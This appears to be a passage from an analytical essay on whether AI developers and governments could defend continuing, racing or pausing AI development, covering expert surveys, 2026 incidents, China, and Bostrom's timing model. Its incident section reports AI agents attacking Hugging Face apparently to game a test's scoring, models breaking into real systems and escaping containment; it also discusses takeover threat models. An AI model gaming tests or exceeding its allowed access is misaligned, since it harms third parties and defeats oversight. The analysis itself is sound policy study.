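|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between the last two editions, but the researchers who answered were probably only a little more worried than before. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so when nearly half of them say 10 per cent or more, a few more such answers can double the median. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that in the 2023 edition, first reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In December 2024 the share was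 51 per cent. The wording varied, but these shares are not far from the 48 per cent of 2022.

Their expectations about timing changed much more. In March 2023, a developer could say that the typical forecast left 36 years until machines could do every task, but by December 2026 that had fallen to about 16. The forecast also depends on the question asked. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer about every task. Portfolio reports that the researchers cannot fully explain the gap.

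The low response rate calls for caution, since people who worry about AI may be more inclined to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is. The survey team also thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less. This matters because those researchers know the newest systems best.

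A developer that made its choice in June 2026 could not have consulted results published that September, so the information constraint excludes them. The developer could, however, have asked its own staff the same question. By December it could read the results, but the answers were two years old and predated everything that happened in 2026.

The evidence from after the summer of 2026 is thinner. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is too small for us to learn much from it, and "very plausible" could mean almost any probability.

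Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, because it found people through its own contacts and most are safety researchers. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

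*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Unlike the typical answer in 2022, his claim concerns systems that developers may be about to build.

Developers cannot make up for the shortage of good estimates by asking language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers probably reflect published polls of experts and the choices developers made in training, so they add almost nothing to what the developers already knew.

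A developer that wants to continue can also find support in the surveys. Asked in December 2024 what speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of respondents chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. Misinformation worried them more than takeover did, with 83 per cent saying that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent saying the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. But many of the same people gave takeover, or something equally bad, a chance of one in ten, so a developer cannot infer that they considered it negligible.

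### The incidents of 2026

In 2023 the case for expecting an AI takeover rested mainly on arguments about future systems. By December 2026 developers also had examples of existing systems doing harmful things nobody had told them to do. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it.

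Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during tests, and in September an internal OpenAI model reached the internet. These events matter here for what a developer should have learnt from them.

The attack shows that isolation can fail even when a company has a strong reason to make it work, and that many agents can join in the same misconduct. If the 700 agents ran on the same model or on closely related ones, they probably shared whatever flaw led to the attack. They were also in touch with one another, so they were not 700 independent pieces of evidence that AI systems tend to behave badly. But their number does show how far one flaw can spread when a developer runs many copies of a system.

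The attack also resembles the behavior Russell's argument describes. The agents seem to have attacked a company because doing so might help them pass a test. A developer in December 2026 could therefore no longer dismiss the basic idea as mere speculation. The attack does not confirm the whole argument, though, which is about much more capable systems that resist being turned off and gather resources on a large scale.

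The incidents are much weaker evidence that a takeover would succeed. The agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking a target outside the test was a smaller step than it would have been for an accounting system. Nothing in SMARTmania's account suggests that they were trying to rule anybody. People noticed, investigated and went on running the company. To take lasting control, a system would have to overcome everyone trying to stop it, for as long as they kept trying.

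The agents' modest motive is only somewhat reassuring, however, because a misaligned AI could take over for mundane reasons. A much more capable system with no political ambition might still take control of a government if it found that doing so would help it get a good score.

The incidents make smaller disasters easier to foresee. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Such an event would be far less serious than a takeover, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of one. But a developer whose agents caused a disaster of that size in 2028 could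 hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

### Reasons to doubt a takeover

The fear of a sudden takeover depends a good deal on the idea of an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest arguments on his side of the debate. He argues that its proponents assume very fast, sustained growth without enough evidence. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a single slow step, such as an experiment that takes months, can delay everything that depends on it.

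Existing examples of AI improving AI do not refute him. Some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes, but such a system might improve itself ten times and then get stuck. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that these systems do not by themselves demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence".

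Experts are divided on this too. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. By late 2026, an intelligence explosion was also an ordinary subject of policy research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge group on what would happen if automated AI research caused one. So a developer could reasonably have agreed with Thorstad in December 2026, but could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had thought of the possibility.

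If Thorstad is right, a takeover could still happen, but probably more slowly. People would have more time to notice and correct problems, which would make continuing with safeguards easier to defend. It would help the case for accelerating much less, because a race is urgent only if a short lead can become an overwhelming one, and slower growth makes that less likely.

Other sceptics doubt the stories about AI destroying humanity. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls them "sci-fi" and says they help frontier laboratories to recruit. The article also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, as saying that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment is a reason to check what laboratories say about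 the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

RAND researchers concluded in a 2025 report that AI could not currently bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. In their scenario for an engineered pandemic, people still planned and carried out the attack. These findings are good reasons to think that the systems of 2025 could not have destroyed humanity on their own, but a developer deciding what to build next needs to know whether the systems of 2028 could.

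*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a collapse of civilisation would not amount to extinction, because even a process that destroyed every major institution would need some further way of reaching all the survivors. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how that would happen, but a takeover doesn't require it, since AI systems could keep lasting control over people who remained alive. The argument is therefore a reason to assign a lower probability to extinction, the worst form of takeover, but it has little effect on the probability of takeover in general.

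Developers can also cite their own assessments. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as "low". This is evidence, since Anthropic knows more about the model than outsiders do. But its checks had recently failed to catch serious problems before the hacking incidents, so a good result should reassure the company less than it would have a year before. The rating also covers only one model, and a decision to continue is mainly about later models.

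### The same decision three years later

If AI took over in 2030, the developer could look back on March 2023 and truthfully say that its model had been far too weak to take control, that experts had expected decades of further work, and that nobody had seen an AI system attack a company on its own initiative. Critics could reply that the developer helped start a competition it could not later stop. This charge is serious, but it concerns what the developer should have expected others to do, which was harder to predict in early 2023.

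The developer of December 2026 would have lost most of this defence. Its agents could act on their own, the expected date had moved much closer, and such agents had already escaped from environments meant to contain them. But it would have gained evidence that it had found and repaired flaws, that outside investigators had examined the largest incident, and that its models were capable enough for useful safety research. This evidence mostly suggests that people can notice and repair failures in present systems. It gives little reason to think they could do the same with a system that is better than its makers at finding flaws.

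The decision became harder to defend mainly because the danger was nearer and failures of control had begun to happen. The median risk estimate rose from 5 to 10 per cent, but I think it is too simple to say that the estimated risk had doubled and the decision had become twice as bad. The survey figures are too rough for that, and they changed less than the medians suggest.

### What the companies said afterwards

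The incidents are also a small test of Hansson's claim that after an accident, organisations admit shortcomings or blame others, and seldom defend themselves by citing expected utility. Anthropic mostly admitted shortcomings in its tests and checks, and OpenAI announced repairs. In these accounts, neither company argued that better AI justified an occasional attack on someone else's computers.

When the companies explain why they keep building, they tend to blame competitors who would carry on without them. Irving rejects this excuse. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that companies overestimate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own.

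Meta fits the pattern less well. Days after one of its models hacked another company, Mark Zuckerberg argued that delaying American releases by even a month could be dangerous. He was weighing harms and benefits soon after an accident, though he was arguing about policy in general and not excusing the hack. Anthropic's Risk Reports also come close to an expected utility argument made in advance, because they weigh benefits against risks.

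Overall, the responses weakly support Hansson. They come from a handful of companies after incidents that were far from catastrophic, and every company had customers and regulators to consider. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic repeated its argument about benefits and risks when speaking to people whom one of its models had seriously harmed.

### Choosing not to find out

Avoiding a test that could bring bad news doesn't necessarily help a developer under the information constraint, because deciding not to test is also a choice that the developer can look back on from the takeover. When it made that choice, the developer knew that the test existed, roughly what running it would require, and what it might reveal.

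Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 in every 1,000 models of a certain kind are dangerous. A month-long test fails 60 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that fails therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous (60 out of 150), and a model that passes has a chance of just under 5 per cent (40 out of 850).

A developer that skips the test is justified only in believing that the risk is still 10 per cent, not 5 per cent. The absence of bad news is not evidence of safety when nobody has looked for any. After a takeover, the developer would have to defend building a model at twice the risk that would have remained after a pass, and explain why it thought a month was too long for a test that catches more than half of all dangerous models.

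The pressure Karnofsky felt under Anthropic's old policy helps explain why a developer might be tempted to skip testing. When a rule attaches serious consequences to bad news, people have a reason not to look for it. A developer that knows it has this incentive has good reason to let someone else choose the tests and publish the results.

The duty to find out has limits. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target, and no developer has to run every conceivable test. Testing can also do harm. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins all happened during tests, so a developer has to be able to defend both its decision to test and how it tests. A developer that cannot safely contain a model during testing has already learned something important about the model.

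A developer might instead say that testing was pointless because it would have built the model whatever the result. That could be a good reason not to spend the month on testing. But the developer would then have to defend being willing to build the model even at a 40 per cent risk.

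## Would a rival that kept building gain dominance?

Suppose the United States pauses alone and China later gains lasting power over it. The American government would have to explain why it took that risk. Its answer depends on whether China was racing, whether China was likely to overtake, whether the resulting lead would be decisive, and whether Chinese leaders would use it to dominate. Dominance requires all four. If each had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of dominance would be about 24 per cent.

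Such a calculation can understate the danger, because a rival might gain dominance in a way nobody has listed. It can also make the pause look worse than it is. China might have come to dominate even if America had kept building, so only the chance that the pause adds counts against it.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival that kept building would gain dominance. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited other signs that no such race was under way: governments were investing relatively little in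 the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight.

These signs vary in strength. Companies profit from the story, which is a reason to check it but not evidence about Chinese intentions. Giving models away would be odd for a state protecting a lead, but it makes sense for one that is behind and wants foreigners to build on its technology. Public speeches are even weaker evidence. The Daily Jagran reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping said "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country", but a leader who was secretly racing could say the same.

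China's chip purchases may be better evidence of whether it is racing to superintelligence. The United States lets Nvidia sell China the H200, though not its best chip, under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every chip it could get. But such a government might also put its own factories first if it expected the United States to cut off its supply, and the United States had tightened its restrictions again on 16 November.

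Supporters of racing reply that intentions are hidden and can change. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require China to have been racing in 2024, only that it would start once its leaders saw what was at stake. This is a good argument against dismantling America's ability to build frontier AI because of China's present behaviour. It is a weaker argument for racing now, because an American race might persuade China's leaders to race too.

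Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize this last possibility. A country that races gives its rival reason to think that mutual restraint is hopeless and that the rival must hurry or be dominated. A country that races because it expects its rival to race can therefore cause the race it feared. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and chip restrictions might provoke China even if America never raced. But if America raced and China raced in response, the American government could not later defend its decision by citing China's race when it should have foreseen that response.

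### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, while Amodei puts Chinese models only six to 12 months behind American ones. Both could be right, because Chinese developers have bought or rented foreign chips and can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation). Neither man is neutral, since Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy and Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China.

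In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China's belief matters as well as the actual gap, because a country that thinks it can win has more reason to race.

Comparisons of published models can mislead in either direction. A developer may keep its best model private, which makes it look further behind than it is. A distilled model may score well on tests although its makers could not have reached that level alone. And a gap measured while both countries are advancing does not show how soon one would overtake if the other stopped.

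Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. If this is right, China might need longer than six to 12 months to pull ahead of an America that had stopped, because it would soon have no newer American models to learn from. Theft could help it catch up faster. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. But stealing from a developer that has paused can only help a rival catch up, and it would have to make any further progress itself, with fewer good chips.

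The risk of being overtaken is therefore fairly low for a pause of a few months and much higher for a pause of several years, especially if Chinese chips improve in the meantime.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

People who argue for racing tend to assume that at some level of AI capability, a country can dominate any country one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that, on a scale of 30 levels, a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from earlier technologies such as electricity that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. A country still has to manufacture drones and other weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

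*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability must come so fast that other states can neither keep up nor see the danger early enough to interfere. The leader must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, and experts disagree about whether that is possible. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

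The best reply for those who favour racing is that a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country automates its research six months before its rival and then progresses ten times as fast. When the rival automates its own research, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old speed. That is well short of the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner thinks separated the two sides in the Gulf War. The leader would need a head start of two to three years to open a gap that large. If it progressed a hundred times as fast, a six-month head start would produce a gap of 50 years.

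So the importance of a short lead depends mainly on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, if one happened. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade (the tenfold case) is likely and that even greater acceleration is possible.

However, a fast explosion would not clearly help the leader. A decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to control the systems that provide it, and both papers argue that people are most likely to lose control when capabilities grow very quickly. If growth were fast enough for a country with a six-month lead to conquer the world, that country might instead be the first victim of its own AI. Some of the branches people count as Chinese dominance are therefore really branches of misaligned takeover, which could equally start in America. A country that paused would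 suffer from such a takeover too.

A country that has fallen behind can also respond by stealing the leader's models, sabotaging its data centres or, as a last resort, threatening to bomb them. People usually cite these options as reasons why America could not keep a decisive lead, but they apply just as well to a Chinese lead.

There is less evidence on whether China's leaders would use a decisive advantage to dominate than on anything else in the story. Xi has offered developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", but we can't infer from this what his government would do with overwhelming power. A state doesn't need to plan for domination in advance, so a cautious government would be right to take the possibility seriously. It would also have to consider the risk of domination at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system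 that let America dominate other states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over Americans, probably more than democratic checks could restrain.

### The dangers that a race adds

A government that races to avoid dominance takes on other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned takeover;
- deliberate misuse of an obedient system by whoever controls it;
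- a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- a series of smaller disruptions that together bring society down;
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, as competition pushes people to rely on them.

Solving alignment would remove only the risk of misaligned takeover. The other four risks need laws, agreements between states and changes in institutions, and a race would not leave enough time for these. The authors say that the five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. That may be too strong, because misuse and preventive war both depend on the assumption that AGI brings a decisive advantage, which the authors question later in the paper.

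They also argue that a race makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to show when a model is dangerous, and a developer gains little from knowing this if competition prevents it from stopping.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers under three headings: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. The danger of being overtaken is easy to forget in a debate about how to win. At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. If the United States lost, it could be worse off than if there had been no race, because the race would have pushed its rival to build the systems sooner.

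Katzke and Futerman argue that any condition that would let a state race without risking war also removes part of the case for racing. If superintelligence threatened a country's survival, its leaders would have reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. A state can avoid such an attack only if its rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean, does not know about the project, or thinks it can win the race itself. But a rival that doesn't understand has no reason to race, and a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race is close and victory is uncertain.

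The argument assumes that leaders are rational and well informed. Rendall and colleagues think real leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. They worry more about a crisis. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so each side might think itself stronger and expect to win a war. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin.

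### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoff table for racing in three steps. Each number below is the payoff to a country that ends up in the situation named at the top of the column.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Risks of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
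| Doubts about a decisive advantage added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefits of cooperation and deterrence added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks alone do not change the best strategy. Racing still yields 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3 and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing then yields the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and more if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

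Only the last step fully removes the dominance of racing. Holding back is now better (5 to 3) if the rival also holds back, but racing is still better (1 to 0) if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to go after a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma, reach the same conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but their support is not fully independent because Dung also worked on that paper.

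The change depends entirely on raising the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that the countries cooperate. Two countries that each happen to hold back while suspecting the other of cheating would not get the full 5.

The table doesn't show how sure a government must be that its rival will hold back, because only the order of its numbers means anything. If the numbers did measure value, holding back would be the better choice when the rival had more than a one in three chance of holding back. If being dominated were worth −10 instead of 0, the order would be the same, but the government would need to be about 85 per cent sure. People who agree on the order of the outcomes can therefore disagree about whether to trust China simply because they differ over how bad its dominance would be.

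The authors do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, and they think no government is ever in that position. They also mention that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, in which case the table could describe a game of chicken.

In this table, a country holds back if it either pauses or continues with safeguards. The paper's objections to racing therefore support continuing at a careful pace at least as much as they support a pause. Someone who wants America to stop alone must also argue that even careful development is too dangerous.

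### Threatening to stop the rival

A country might pause more safely if it could stop its rival from pulling ahead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from trying to build superintelligence, an idea they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried, the others would sabotage its project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with missiles.

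Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the proposal, mainly because it could buy time, but are unsure whether to recommend it. Frontier projects may become so secure that sabotage and hacking no longer work, which would leave only missiles. A state might fire them at the wrong data centre because it misread the activity there. The threat also deters only leaders who know about it and believe it. Better methods may eventually let developers train powerful models without huge data centres, leaving no obvious target.

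A country that paused and relied on deterrence would also face a problem of timing. An attack would do the least harm early on, but at that stage the rival's work looks like ordinary business and few would believe a threat to attack it. Later the threat is more credible, but the rival may have strong defences and may be close to a decisive advantage. The government would have to say in advance what it would attack and when, and to justify that plan in the branch where it led to a nuclear war.

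### Could anyone check a joint pause?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections, which have worked in the past when the thing being inspected was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and separate from the rest of the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to be both. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public. An inspector might find the same kind of chips in the same kind of building whether the company was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

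Finding a large data centre is easier than finding out what its chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the second task as a central problem for research. States would also have to punish cheating severely, because a successful cheat could gain so much, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

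A joint pause is therefore probably easiest to check in its first years. A government that signs one should ask how long the checks would keep working and what it hopes to learn about controlling AI in that time.

Sharing safety research needs much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because such use in either country would have endangered both. Rendall and colleagues think AI safety research could work the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might also make them more useful to an army, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

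### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the United States and China warn each other about AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called the first an AI dialogue.

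The difference in wording is smaller than it looks, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The American title therefore does not show that either government is worried about systems that surpass people. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it.

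The summer's incidents show how the channel might be useful. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such a break-in would likely prompt a warning. But he said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

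*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that Bessent also wants the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release. Discussing these tests could matter more for a pause than the hotline, because inspectors from the two countries cannot enforce a limit on dangerous models until they agree on how to identify them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed people must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. According to the more general Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains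 under human control". If both sides keep the promise, it would reduce one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues fear in a crisis, but neither has explained how the other could check its compliance.

None of this limits the development of AI. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" on the same day, and McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The talks are weak evidence that China would respond to an American pause. They are stronger evidence against the claim that China will not discuss the dangers at all, so a government that chose to race in December 2026 could not use that claim to justify its choice.

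### Defending the choice under a rival's rule

If America raced and China still came to dominate, the American government would need evidence from 2026 that China was racing or would have raced whatever America did, in order to defend its decision. The public evidence doesn't show this, so the government would have to rely on secret intelligence, and its defence would be weak if it had relied on company lobbyists instead. It would also have to show that racing gave America a better chance of staying ahead than continuing with safeguards, given that America was already ahead, and that it had protected American models. If China won by stealing them, America's race would have supplied the systems China used to dominate it, after years of warnings that the companies' security was too weak to stop a determined state.

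To justify having paused alone, an American government would need evidence of danger, a plan to restart, and good evidence that China was not racing at the time. It would also have to show that it could have noticed if China had started racing, for example from chip purchases or electricity use. The pause must have been shorter than the time China needed to overtake, allowing for theft. The government would also need reason to think that a short Chinese lead would not be decisive before America could recover.

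This last point would be the hardest to establish, because it depends on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, which nobody knows. The less a government knows about that speed, the shorter the pause it can defend. On the public evidence of December 2026, an American government could make a reasonable case for pausing alone for a few months. To justify a two-year pause, it would need either much better information about Chinese progress than the rough estimates of Bessent and Amodei, or an agreement under which China paused too.

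## Lost benefits and imposed risks

A government can keep its rivals from gaining dominance, avoid a takeover and still have chosen wrongly. Suppose the leading states jointly pause development for ten years from 2027. When development resumes, the new systems prove easy to control and soon help doctors cure most cancers and slow ageing. By then, more than 600 million people have died, and their families ask why the states paused.

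People who later object to the pause can't just say that AI turned out to be safe, because nobody knew that in 2027. To respect the information constraint, they have to argue that the pause was wrong even though AI looked dangerous at the time.

### The complaint of the people who died waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the best argument for giving weight to lost benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, whereas critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will certainly kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously.

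Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, that a failed launch would kill everybody, and that a successful one would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

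The argument is strongest for the old, the sick and the poor. They have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. Bostrom adds that many moral views give extra weight to the worst off, which favours an earlier launch. So the families could say that healthy and comfortable people chose a pause that suited themselves.

The figure of 62 million deaths a year is an upper limit on the lives lost to a pause, since AI might prevent only some of those deaths. If new treatments take ten years to reach patients, the people who lose their lives to a pause are mostly those who die a decade later, just before the delayed treatments arrive. Someone who dies in the first year of the pause would have died anyway. A pause may also delay the benefits by less than its own length, just as Lifland expects Anthropic's six weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few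 days.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Few people want to give up advanced AI for ever, so Bostrom also asks when to launch it. His basic timing model has four inputs: the yearly death rate before launch (*m*₀ = 1/40), the death rate after a successful launch (*m*₁ = 1/1,400), the present risk that a launch would kill everyone (*p*₀), and the fraction *g* by which safety work reduces that risk each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the wait that gives people alive today the longest expected life is

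*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then *r* is 0.1054, the expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or about 1.073, and the best wait is about eight months. So on these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the chance that everybody dies is still 18.6 per cent.

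The table shows how the wait changes with the assumptions when the risk falls by a tenth each year. The first four rows come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, and the last applies the formula to a smaller gain in life expectancy.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 8 months | 9.4 years |
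| The same, but future years count for 3% less with each year that passes | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| As in the row above, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| As in the row above, but extra years count for less the longer one lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, and future years count in full | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |

The short waits depend mostly on the assumption that AI will more or less abolish ageing. If it adds only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait with an initial risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to almost eleven years. Beyond a certain point, longer lives barely shorten the wait, which would still be about five months with a life expectancy of 14,000 years.

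How long to wait also depends on the speed of safety research, and the wait is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth having. If research achieves nothing, waiting is usually pointless, and if it removes 99 per cent of the risk each year, a wait of less than ten months is enough for a risk of 20 per cent.

Bostrom's model also assumes too high a death rate. A rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. He chose it because people have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of those years, so fewer than one in a hundred dies in any one year. A short pause would therefore lose far fewer lives than his model implies. If a year's pause lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, it saves 160 million lives on average and loses at most 62 million. By the tenth year, the risk would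 be falling by only about 0.8 percentage points a year, and another year's wait would save about as many lives as it lost. With the actual death rate, the best wait is closer to ten years than to eight months, even for someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live. It would be somewhat shorter than ten years because those people would die at a higher rate as they aged.

Both sides in the imagined dispute over the ten-year pause could use these figures. A government that had good reason in 2027 to put the risk at 20 per cent, and to expect research to reduce it by a tenth each year, could defend most of the ten years. If the risk was 2 per cent, or if the research had stopped producing results by 2030, the families would have a strong complaint.

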